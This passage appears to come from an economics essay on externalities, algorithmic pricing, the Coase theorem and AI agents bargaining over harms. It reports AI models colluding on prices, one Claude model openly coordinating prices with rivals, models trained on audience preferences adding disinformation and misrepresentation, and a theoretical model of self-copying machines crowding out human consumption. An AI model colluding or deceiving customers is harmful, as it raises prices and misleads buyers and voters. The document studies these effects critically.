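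On a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs reached 70% to 90%. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Programs with no memory, which can't punish a price cut, earned little more than competitive profits, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. This suggests that the high prices came from a strategy and not from a failure to learn. Adding firms weakened collusion, but it was still substantial with three or four.

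The programs learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting, so it was unclear whether real sellers would do the same. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

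Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov, report in a 2023 summary with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. Nobody published a list of adopters, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in at least two telltale ways within four weeks, such as more frequent changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because stations with better prospects might have been keener to adopt, the researchers used each brand's overall adoption to predict whether one of its stations would adopt. They had no direct evidence of wrongdoing, but after full adoption, stations became quicker to match a rival's price cuts but not its price rises.

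Language models can price above the competitive level without the long training that Calvano's algorithms needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each model's instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a machine. The study tested two versions of the instructions, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level under both. The sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's under the version that repeated the importance of profit instead of mentioning that lower prices sell more.

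Fish and colleagues also tested whether trying to avoid a price war was part of the cause. They rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The model then set substantially higher prices. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

Other experiments show that this kind of collusion breaks down fairly easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% if one of them cared only about the present, and to 7% if one had less data about the other's prices. Three patient sellers reached a markup of 36%, though more slowly, while four reached 11% and five only 3%. Pairing a larger model with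 a smaller one had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

The way a firm sets up its model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs ended up pricing near cost. So did language models that received a summary of their own profits every 25 periods and then chose how often to charge each price. But models that received the full list of recent prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period kept prices high. The same model can therefore produce competitive or collusive prices depending on a technical choice its owner may have made to save money on computing.

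Some models also coordinate openly when they can. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival sellers and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

Collusion among dyers would reduce dyeing and so help the river a little. If it raised the price by 22%, from 2 to 2.44, output would fall from 10 to 9.56 and the harm from 40 to about 38. Customers would pay for this, and the dyers would still have no reason to install filters.

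### Models trained to win an audience

Sellers also compete in what they tell customers. If customers can't check a claim, a seller loses sales by being honest, just as it does by using filters. *Moloch's Bargain* measured how honesty changes when models learn from an audience's choices.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each picked the version they preferred. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning version. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Each method used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models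 to be truthful.

Models trained by the second method beat the originals in 50.5% to 57.5% of head-to-head contests, depending on the model and the job. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of messages with each kind before and after training by the second method.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
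| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Some of the falsehoods were small but clear. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

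The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama produced those results under different training methods. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The social media figures do belong together. Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, and its posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024.

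The 14.0% rise is also weak evidence by itself. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times. It found misrepresentation in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained Llama's. Nearly all of the increase comes from the single low reading of 1.76%. The increase in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, because all three readings were below 1.8% before training and above 4.6% after it.

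El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the kind of bad behaviour that training produces seems to depend on what the audience rewards.

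Real people found the trained model more persuasive, preferring its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But they only compared texts and didn't receive the products, so they couldn't be disappointed by them later. El and Zou note that real users might know enough to penalize fabrications, which could reduce the problem.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. Each model learned from contests between two of its own messages, and the number of rival sellers never varied. A monopolist who wanted to sell more could train a model the same way. Competition adds pressure on sellers who would rather not train this way, since a model that wins 56% of comparisons takes customers from one that doesn't. Laws against false advertising reduce the temptation, and some AI companies add limits of their own. OpenAI's service blocked training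 on El and Zou's election material but had no comparable limit for sales or social media.

### Machines that copy themselves

In these experiments people chose how to train the models, but competition can also select among AI systems without anyone intending the result. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Everyone is a price-taker, and no machine harms anyone directly.

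The machines wear out after one round of production, so some of the output has to replace them. They share a fixed supply of electricity. Suppose $H$ million machines produce $4H/(1+H)$ million units, and each unit can be either a new machine or something for people to consume. One million machines produce 2 million units. Half of these replace the machines, and people consume the other half. Two million machines produce about 2.67 million units, which leaves 0.67 million for people. Three million machines produce 3 million units, all of which go to replacing them. The efficient number is one million.

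Each machine's software determines how the machine divides its output. A machine of type $h$ makes up to $h$ copies of itself, including its software, before it makes anything for people. The efficient type makes exactly one copy. A machine's owner can't change its software but decides how much electricity it gets and can unplug it.

Now suppose that a copying error produces a few machines with $h = 1.01$. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium *evolutionarily stable* if no small group of such mutants can spread. They consider three cases, which differ in what buyers know about a machine.

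If buyers can see each machine's type, every equilibrium is efficient and, by Theorem 1, some are stable. Suppose a normal machine and the electricity to run it cost 1 each. Its owner sells one new machine and one unit of consumer goods for 1 each and breaks even. A mutant makes 1.01 copies and 0.99 units of goods. If nobody will pay for the copies, running the mutant brings in 0.99 and costs 1 in electricity, so its owner unplugs it. But if the copies also sold for 1, the owner would have no reason to unplug it, and mutants would spread even though buyers could see the type.

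*Buyers can't tell machines apart.* All machines now sell at one price and get the same electricity. The mutants make 1.01 copies for every copy that a normal machine makes, so their share of the population grows each generation. By Theorem 2, the only stable equilibrium is one where machines produce only machines. The example has three million machines at that point, each with just enough electricity to replace itself. No mutant can spread there, because no machine can make more than one copy.

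*Buyers can see a machine's performance, but with some error.* Ely and Szentes consider this the realistic case. Before buying a machine, people see a reading equal to the number of copies its parent made plus a random error between $-a$ and $a$. A normal machine makes one copy, so any reading up to $1 + a$ could come from a normal machine, and buyers treat all machines with such readings alike. A higher reading can only come from a mutant.

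Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the error is at most $x$. A machine that makes $h$ copies gets a reading of at most $1 + a$ with probability $G(1+a-h)$. In the worst case for the mutants, buyers destroy all their copies whenever the reading is higher. The average number of copies that survive undetected is then

$$h\,G(1+a-h).$$

If this is more than 1, the mutants outgrow the normal machines, which exactly replace themselves.

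Suppose $a = 0.1$ and the errors have a triangular distribution, so that small errors are common and errors near 0.1 are very rare. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies has a $0.01^2/(2 \times 0.1^2)$, or 0.5%, chance of detection, so its growth factor is $1.01 \times 0.995 = 1.00495$. Smaller mutations have a better ratio of extra copies to detection risk, because halving the extra copies cuts the chance of detection to a quarter.

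Theorem 3 generalizes this. As long as buyers' information is imperfect, however slightly, the only stable equilibrium is again the one where people consume nothing. The proof starts from $h = 1$, where the growth factor is exactly 1, and asks what happens as $h$ rises. The factor changes at the rate

$$G(1+a-h) - h\,g(1+a-h),$$

where $g$ is the density of the errors, meaning how common errors of each size are. Ely and Szentes assume that $g$ is continuous, so it falls to zero at the edge of the range. Near $h = 1$ the first term is then close to 1 and the second close to 0, so a slightly selfish machine always grows.

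The proof depends on this assumption. Suppose every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies then has a 5% chance of detection. If buyers destroy every machine they catch, the mutants' growth factor is $1.01 \times 0.95 = 0.9595$, so their number falls by about 4% a generation. The phrase "however slightly" is therefore too strong for errors like these. If errors instead follow a bell curve, a normal machine could produce any reading, so buyers in the model never single out the mutants.

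The theorem also leaves open how long the takeover would take. With triangular errors and $a = 0.1$, mutants that start as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations at this rate to become as numerous as the normal machines. If buyers' information were ten times as precise, the fastest growth the bound guarantees would be a factor of about 1.00005 per generation, and the same change would take roughly 276,000 generations, leaving people a lot of time to act.

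For instance, a regulator could scrap machines with suspicious readings as well as those with impossible ones. With triangular errors and a cut-off of 1.05, 87.5% of normal machines' copies would survive. Mutants' copies would survive 82% of the time, or about 0.83 per machine with the extra copying, so the mutants would lose ground. But firms would have to replace the eighth of normal machines that the regulator scraps by mistake, and no single buyer has a reason to pay for that, because a buyer who gets a mutant loses nothing as long as its copies pass inspection and sell at the normal price.

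The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in a post also titled *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested three other changes to the model. One is to allow better contracts between people and machines than destroying the mutants, which seems promising if machines respond to incentives. Another is to let mutants grow at the expense of other machines instead of people. A third is to drop the assumption of constant returns, under which doubling both machines and electricity doubles output, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. But the model already has something like rising costs, because electricity is fixed and each additional machine adds less output than the one before. In the example, this stops the machines from multiplying beyond three million, by which point people have nothing.

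Hadfield and Koh describe the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. In the theorem's terms, markets are incomplete because buyers can't pay one price for a normal machine and another for a mutant that looks the same. The goods people consume do have a price, but they disappear anyway because the market can't price the trait that determines how many of them a machine makes. A price on clean water could fail in the same way if dyers competed using machines whose effect on the river was hard to measure.

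People in this model also own every firm and all the electricity, the kind of ownership *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relied on. But in the stable equilibrium, machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so the owners have no income.

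## The Coase theorem and its limits

Coase's alternative to putting a price on pollution is for the people involved to make a deal. Most economists in 1960 followed Arthur Pigou, who held that the government should restrain whoever causes a harm, usually with a tax. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase objected that harm is reciprocal: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." Closing the dye works on the river would save the laundry 24 in spoiled washing but cost the dye works' owner 36 in profit. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

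Many readers found this offensive. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the debate, quotes William Baumol's complaint that by this logic a murder victim is always an accessory to the crime. But Coase was comparing costs, not assigning blame, and Medema points out that the argument is not a recommendation to make victims pay.

### Two bargains over one river

An *entitlement* is a legal right that settles who must pay whom, such as a right to pollute or a right to clean water. Coase's main example was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops, but we can use the dye works again. It earns $12q - q^2$ from $q$ units of activity and costs the laundry 4 per unit, so the best level is 4 units.

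Suppose the law lets the dye works pollute, so it starts at 6 units. Cutting back to 5 units costs it 1 in profit and saves the laundry 4. Cutting back to 4 units costs another 3 and again saves the laundry 4. A further cut would cost 5, which is more than the laundry would pay, so they stop at 4 units. In total the dye works loses 4 in profit and the laundry saves 8, and any payment between 4 and 8 leaves both better off.

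Now suppose the laundry has a right to clean water, so the dye works can't operate without the laundry's permission. Running at 4 units would earn the dye works 32 and cost the laundry 16, so they can agree on any payment to the laundry between 16 and 32.

The table shows the results if the two owners split the gain from the deal evenly.

| Who holds the right | Activity before the deal | Activity after | Payment | Dye works ends with | Laundry ends with | Net gain |
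|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye works | 6 | 4 | 6, from the laundry | 38 | −22 | 16 |
| Laundry | 0 | 4 | 24, from the dye works | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The river ends up equally dirty either way, but each owner is 30 better off holding the right than not holding it.

The dye works cuts back even though it has the right to pollute, because the laundry will pay up to 4 to prevent each unit, and dyeing a unit means turning that money down. Farnsworth explains in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)* that in Coase's argument a refused payment counts as a cost, just as a bill does.

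Bargaining can succeed even where prices fail. In the earlier example of severe harm, a price on each extra unit could leave the two businesses earning a total of 31, although closing the laundry would raise the total to 36. In 1977 the editors of the *Journal of Economic Theory* wrote that David Starrett's work on such problems had destroyed the validity of Coase's result. Medema credits Adam Gifford with the reply, a year later, that bargainers can compare whole plans instead of moving one unit at a time. The two owners can compare both totals, close the laundry and share the extra 5.

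### A right that nobody can sell

Suppose the harm of 4 per unit falls on fish instead of the laundry, on some scale that makes the two comparable. If the dye works holds the right, nobody offers it the 4 to 8 that would persuade it to cut back, so it stays at 6 units and the net gain is 12. If the fish hold the right and an inspector enforces it, the dye works would pay up to 32 to operate at 4 units, but nobody has the authority to accept for the fish, so it stays at 0 units and the net gain is 0.

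A right that nobody can sell yields a lower net gain than no right at all, even with the harm to the fish counted in full. Someone who cares only about the fish might still be content with it, because they do best at 0. If there is also no inspector, the right changes nothing and the dye works runs at 6.

So a right alone is not enough. Someone has to enforce it, be able to agree to exceptions, and be able to spend money on something that is good for the fish. A payment of 20 compensates the laundry as soon as it arrives, but it does nothing for the fish until someone spends it on, say, restoring a spawning ground upstream.

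### Who holds the right, and why it matters to the poor

Medema distinguishes two claims in Coase's result. The *efficiency claim* is that the parties will reach an efficient outcome. The *invariance claim* is that they will reach the same outcome regardless of who holds the right at the start. Both are true of the dye works and the laundry if bargaining is costless, because each owner cares only about money and has enough of it.

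The invariance claim can fail when households are involved. Suppose it would cost the dye works 300 to keep the water clean for one family downstream. The family has savings of 100 and would want at least 500 to put up with dirty water. If the family holds the right, the water stays clean, because the dye works won't pay 500 to save 300. If the dye works holds the right, the water gets dirty, because the family can't pay 300. Both outcomes are efficient, since neither leaves a trade that would help both sides.

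Coase thought that these wealth effects would normally be small enough to neglect. That is reasonable for two businesses, but not for D, who lives downstream and owns nothing. D can't pay anything for clean water, however badly the pollution hurts. If the law gives D the right, D can keep the water clean or sell the right, perhaps for nearly 300. For someone without income, who holds the right at the start may matter more than any later bargaining.

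Even people with money don't always treat turning down a payment as equivalent to paying the same amount. Farnsworth gives the example of an overbooked flight. Few passengers will accept $200 to take a flight two hours later, but many would probably give up their seats if they had to pay $200 to keep them. Experiments often find this kind of gap between what people demand to give something up and what they would pay for it, though some researchers attribute part of the gap to subjects misunderstanding the task. Medema cites a 2014 review which found that the gap is larger for environmental goods and for health and safety than for ordinary purchases, and that it tends to shrink with experience. This suggests that people downstream will often demand more to give up clean water than they would pay to get it.

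### What Coase thought of the costless world

*Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. Coase's result assumes there are none. The name "theorem" comes from a 1966 textbook by George Stigler, not from Coase.

Stigler attended the dinner where Coase defended the idea to about twenty sceptical economists from Chicago. By Stigler's account, the vote was twenty to one for Pigou at the start and twenty-one to nothing for Coase at the end. Medema reports that nobody voted, although Coase agreed that the story captured the spirit of the evening.

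Stigler took the theorem from a bargaining result that takes up 14 of the paper's 44 pages. Much of the rest is about what to do when bargaining is expensive, which mattered more to Coase. In his Nobel lecture, Coase (1991), in *The Institutional Structure of Production*, called the theorem a "stepping stone" to the study of economies with positive transaction costs. It showed that Pigou's taxes were unnecessary in the world without transaction costs that economists had been assuming, and so gave them a reason to drop that assumption. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, complained that even markets have no purpose in a theory without transaction costs, because they exist to make trading cheaper. Stigler thought a world without these costs would be as strange as one without friction, and would have no banks or insurance companies.

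Some of the theorem's defenders extend this reasoning to future generations, arguing that if negotiation takes no time, then time is no obstacle to bargaining. Medema reports the argument without saying whether it is reassuring. It probably isn't, because people who haven't been born yet can't negotiate today, however low real negotiating costs fall.

A deeper problem is deciding what counts as a transaction cost. The theorem is false if the term covers only things like paperwork and travel, because people can fail to agree even when those are free. If the term covers everything that could prevent a good deal, the theorem is true almost by definition. In 2000, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson described an extreme version, the "super Coase theorem", by which rational people always reach an efficient outcome, however high the costs of bargaining, because any deal they didn't make wasn't worth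 the trouble. By that standard, the dye works at 6 units is efficient as long as the laundry's owner finds negotiation tiresome enough. Medema uses the broad definition and treats the theorem as a benchmark for finding out which of its assumptions has failed. The failures that matter most here would remain even if talking were free.

### When neither side knows what the other would accept

In the bargains above, both owners knew all the figures. Now suppose that the laundry holds the right, and the dye works wants permission for one more batch. The batch would earn the dye works $v$ and cost the laundry $c$. Each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each owner knows only their own. The batch should go ahead whenever $v$ is greater than $c$, which would produce an average gain of 1/6.

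Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can achieve this without money from outside. The dye works can understate what the batch is worth to it in the hope of a lower price. To remove this incentive to lie, the procedure must leave it a share of the gain that grows with $v$ at a rate equal to the chance that the batch goes ahead. Under the efficient rule that chance is $v$, so a dye works with profit $v$ must expect to keep at least $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all values of $v$. By the same reasoning, the laundry must also expect to keep at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, twice what the batch produces on average.

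The best possible procedure lets the batch go ahead only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. If $x$ is the difference between them, the average gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84% of 1/6. A fairly simple method can reach this figure. Each owner writes down a price, and if the dye works' offer is at least as high as the laundry's demand, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium the dye works offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$ and the laundry asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$. With $v = 0.6$ and $c = 0.45$, the offer is about 0.48 and the demand 0.55, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 0.15.

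Private information damages the invariance claim more than it reduces the gain, of which 16% is lost. If the dye works holds the right instead, the best procedure stops the batch only when $c$ exceeds $v$ by at least 1/4. When the two figures are closer than that, which happens 7 times in 16, the outcome depends on who held the right at the start. Medema describes a more general result by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page, in which private information leads to too much pollution when polluters hold the rights and too little when victims do.

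Easier communication doesn't solve this, because neither owner has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell (1987) argued in *Information and the Coase Theorem* that, for this reason, free bargaining may not lead to efficiency. Economists have designed procedures that draw out honest answers, but according to Medema, Farrell and others note that these need some central direction, which takes away much of the theorem's appeal as an argument for letting people settle things themselves.

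### Crowds

Private information is a much bigger problem when many people share the benefit. Suppose 10,000 households live along the river, and filters would cost 3 per household. Each household values them at between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely, so the average is 5 and the filters are almost certainly worth buying. But, as with Lindahl prices, each household has a reason to understate how much it values clean water, and a voluntary scheme can't charge a household that claims to value the filters at 0.

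George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, in cases like this, the chance of getting the filters under any voluntary scheme that pays for itself falls to zero as the number of households grows. A compulsory charge of 3 would fund the filters and leave the average household 2 better off, but it would hurt the three in ten households that value the filters at less than 3. A voluntary scheme would protect those households from losing money, but a large group would then almost certainly go without filters.

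People may fail to agree even when they know everything about one another. Dixit and Olson separate the decision to join a negotiation from the negotiation itself. Suppose filters cost 8 and three households value them at 5 each. Those who attend a meeting will bargain perfectly, buy the filters if they are worth it to those present, and split the cost. If two attend, each pays 4 and gains 1, while the one that stays at home gains 5 without paying. If all three reason alike and none can count on the others, each attends with probability 3/7, and they get the filters only 39% of the time.

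More beneficiaries make the problem worse. With ten such households, the filters are worth 50 in total and still cost 8, but each household turns up only about 7.5% of the time, and the chance that at least two do is about 17%.

If everyone knew which two households had to pay, both would turn up, but each household would rather be one of the other eight. The households could also agree to buy nothing unless all ten turn up, which would make each one's attendance decisive. But they know that if only two turn up, those two will gain by buying anyway.

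Bargaining among three or more parties can also move from one deal to another without settling. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in 1981, which Medema reproduces. Applied to the river, the example has a laundry and two dye works with the right to pollute. Alone, the first dye works earns 3, the second earns 8, and the laundry earns 24. The two dye works could earn 15 together, the first and the laundry could earn 31, and the second and the laundry could earn 36. All three together could earn 40, which is the best outcome. For this deal to hold, every pair must get at least as much as it could earn on its own. The pairs' earnings add up to 15 + 31 + 36 = 82, which counts each party twice, so the three need at least 41 between them. They have only 40, so under any split some pair can do better by leaving.

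If the laundry holds the right instead, the problem disappears, because the dye works can't earn anything without the laundry's consent. In 1981, Coase replied to the example that the parties would tire of going in circles, or would sign contracts with penalties for leaving. Later work that Medema describes also makes the problem look less common. Alex Robson found that if all payoffs are equally likely, the theorem holds five times in six. Still, making negotiation easier could do harm in this case, because it lets the parties keep reopening the deal.

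### Threats

If victims pay polluters to cut back, polluters can earn money by threatening to pollute. Suppose the owner of the dye works has the right to pollute, normally runs at 6 units, and announces a plan to run at 8 unless the laundry pays. At 8 units, profit and harm are both 32. A laundry that believes the threat will pay up to 16 to bring activity down to 4. Without the threat, it would have paid no more than 8.

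If the laundry pays, activity still ends at 4 units and only the payment is larger. But the laundry may doubt the threat, because running at 8 units would cost the owner 4 in profit. If the owner then does so for a while to seem serious, their combined net gain over that period is 0.

New polluters may also arrive. If anyone can open a dye works upstream, paying one owner to cut back encourages others to set up and ask for the same. A charity that paid on behalf of the fish would face the same problem. Medema answers that the theorem assumes complete property rights, so a newcomer has to buy a right from an existing holder. Coase had also ruled out spending whose only purpose is to establish a claim, but he did so in a 1959 paper and didn't repeat it in 1960.

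### Bargaining in the laboratory

Given all these obstacles, the first experiments were surprisingly favourable to the theorem. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had people bargain over a choice that affected how much money each would receive. A coin toss decided who could make the choice alone if they didn't agree, the equivalent of holding the right. In this study and a 1986 follow-up, bargaining ended efficiently in about 95% of the experiments where everyone knew all the payoffs. Groups of up to 38 people did about as well as pairs. The results were only somewhat worse when people knew just their own payoffs and had to decide whether to reveal them.

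The law professor Mark Kelman objected that bargaining over money is different from bargaining over a physical harm, such as smoke in someone's lungs. Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer (1987), in *Fear and Loathing in the Coase Theorem*, responded by making the loser of the bargain hold a harmless but foul-tasting liquid in their mouth for 20 seconds. The pairs still reached the efficient outcome in 38 of 40 trials.

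The subjects in the 1982 experiment didn't bargain quite as economic theory assumes. In one version, the winner of a coin toss could take $12 alone, or the pair could agree to share $14. Winners typically settled for $7. They were less generous in later experiments where they felt they had earned the right. So some of the early success may reflect people's sense of fairness about a coin toss, which wouldn't necessarily carry over to the owner of a dye works.

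Later experiments with more realistic conditions gave mixed results. McKelvey and Page found that private information made talks break down more often, and that the outcome depended substantially on who held the right. Other researchers found that informal talk beforehand, costly delay and uncertainty about who held the right all helped. The uncertainty may have helped because neither side could rely on a strong position.

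Hoffman and Spitzer concluded that judges should presume that groups of up to 38 people can settle such matters for themselves. That conclusion goes too far, because the experimenters had already found the parties, brought them together and told them what was at stake. Everyone the decision affected was also there to object.

### Neighbours who would not deal

For a study published in 1999, Ward Farnsworth asked the lawyers in twenty *nuisance* cases whether the parties had bargained after judgment. Nuisance cases are disputes over things like noise, smells and smoke that interfere with someone's use of their land. In each case the court had given one side a clear right, and bargaining looked easy. None of the parties had traded the right after judgment, and most hadn't tried. None of the lawyers thought the parties would have made a deal if the case had gone the other way.

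The lawyers blamed bitterness and a reluctance to put a price on the rights. Shmueli (2015), in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, reports that clients saw paying as a bribe. Farnsworth compares it to paying people in a cinema to be quiet, which seems to accept that they had a right to make noise.

The sample is small, and the cases were unusual because the parties had fought to a judgment instead of settling. Even if the twenty cases had been a random sample, a true bargaining rate as high as 14% would still produce no bargains about 5% of the time. Richard Posner suggested that the judges may have given the right to whichever side valued it more, which would leave nothing to bargain about. That would require very accurate judges, since even judges who chose correctly nine times in ten would get all twenty cases right only about 12%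 of the time.

People who hate each other can still reach a deal. Shmueli describes Jewish couples in which the husband refuses to grant a religious divorce. The wife sues in a civil court, wins damages, and then offers to give them up if he agrees to the divorce. These couples may hate each other as much as any neighbours do, but they often bargain successfully. A likely reason is that each has something the other badly wants and can't get elsewhere.

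Larger studies of divorce also give the theorem some support. When American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, the right to decide passed from the spouse who wanted to stay to the one who wanted to leave. Justin Wolfers estimated in 2006 that without bargaining this would have raised the divorce rate by roughly 50 percentage points. The actual rise was about half a point, although divorces jumped for some years after each change. Other studies disagree. The couples' children also had a large stake in the result but were not parties to the bargain.

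Where money is at stake and people are used to dealing with one another, contracts can work well. Economists had used pollination as a standard example of a benefit that nobody pays for, but Steven Cheung found in 1973 that beekeepers and orchard owners had a thriving trade in it. Still, a small obstacle can prevent a deal. In an Illinois programme, some unemployed workers could claim $500 if they found a job and kept it for four months, while for others the employer could claim the money instead. The two sides could have shared the money either way, so by the invariance claim it shouldn't matter who received it. But John Donohue found that workers were far more likely than employers to collect it. Critics replied that employers may not have known about the programme, and that the payment is awkward to bring up in a job interview.

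Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County in California to study Coase's example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land. The law made the cattle's owner liable in some areas but not in others. Neighbours settled their disputes, often in the same way wherever they lived, as the invariance claim predicts. But they paid little attention to the law and didn't bargain over rights. They followed a local custom that people are responsible for what their animals do. The custom works because neighbours deal with each other for years, so a rancher who ignores it can expect trouble later. A dye works' owner who lives next to the laundry has a similar reason to be considerate towards it, but not towards the fish or the people who will live there in 2086, because the owner need not expect any trouble from them.

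## AI agents as bargainers over harms

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes that AI agents bargain for people, so that people can settle many of the harms that governments now regulate. Neighbours who have fought in court are often too bitter to bargain, and ten thousand households along a river rarely meet. An AI agent has no grudge from the lawsuit and could contact all ten thousand households in seconds.

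### A price for diesel fumes

In the main example, a family with an asthmatic child lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The scheme works like this:

1. The family's agent learns what they care about, mostly by talking with them. It might learn that they put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.
2. The agent broadcasts a price for any truck that wants to enter the street, and sets it high because of the asthma.
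3. The truck's agent works out whether it is cheaper to pay this "clean air fee" or to take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the street's agents drop the price to zero or below.
4. Where a harm reaches many people, their agents form a coalition. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents can answer with one collective price.
5. Automatic escrow accounts hold the money until both sides have kept the agreement, and cheats get a bad reputation. Courts deal with anyone who still refuses to pay.

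It's unclear how well an agent can learn what a person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The trading itself went well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. An agent with years of information about a family should do better, but the harm that fumes do to a child is probably harder to judge than a person's taste in novels.

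The fee also depends on residents having a right to clean air. If truck operators have a right to use the street, the family must pay them to stay away, and each household can wait for its neighbours to pay.

If every household receives a fee, people can gain by claiming to represent households that don't exist. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents make it harder to detect one person posing as many, and discuss remedies such as digital identity cards and iris scans. Agents may greatly reduce the cost of finding the other parties to a bargain, but could increase the cost of checking that those parties exist.

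### The bargaining club

Suppose a developer needs every nearby homeowner to agree to an ugly building. One of them might demand an absurd sum. Krier proposes a voluntary club in which each member privately tells the software the least they would accept, and the software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier claims that under these rules "being honest about your true minimum is the smartest move". Asking for more could prevent a deal, and it wouldn't increase a member's own payment because everyone receives the same price.

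An example shows that this is generally false when everyone has to agree. Suppose ten homeowners would each need at least $4,000 to accept the building, so it should go ahead if it is worth at least $40,000 to the developer. The homeowners know only that its value to the developer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. If they are all honest, the club asks for $40,000 and the deal goes through 60% of the time. But the homeowners gain nothing, because each receives exactly their minimum.

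Now suppose that the club pays members what they asked for, and one of them adds $x$ to their figure. That member's average gain is

$$\frac{x(60-x)}{100},$$

which is highest at $x = 30$, where it is 9. If all ten reason this way, each adds about 5.5, the club asks for about 94.5, and the deal goes through only about 5% of the time.

Giving everyone an equal share of the total doesn't make honesty the best choice either. A member who adds 30 now gets only a tenth of it, so the average gain falls from 9 to 0.9 but remains positive. Equal shares stop the members from competing with one another. They all want the club to ask for 70, as a monopolist would, and the building goes ahead 30% of the time.

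Equal payments work worse when people's minimums differ. Suppose nine homeowners would accept 3 each, but the tenth has an asthmatic child and needs 13 because of the dust. The total is still 40, but equal shares would be 4, far too little for the tenth. An equal payment that everyone would accept would have to be 13 each, or 130 in total, and no deal is possible.

Krier's claim holds for a different kind of sale. Suppose a developer needs any three of five plots, whose owners would accept at least 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The developer buys the three cheapest and pays each owner 7, the lowest figure among the owners who don't sell. The owner who would accept 3 gains nothing by asking for 6, and loses the sale by asking for 8. Honesty is best because the developer can do without any particular owner. Neighbours of the same building can't replace one another in this way.

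One rule would make it best for each of the ten homeowners to report their minimum honestly. It pays each homeowner the building's value to the developer minus the total the other nine need, and charges the developer the sum of all ten minimums. If the building is worth 60 and each homeowner needs 4, each receives 24, for a total of 240. The developer pays only 40, so someone else has to provide the other 200. This shortfall is an instance of the impossibility results for private information, which still hold when AI agents do the bargaining. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, writes of trading technology in general that "Impossibility results persist; only their cost moves."

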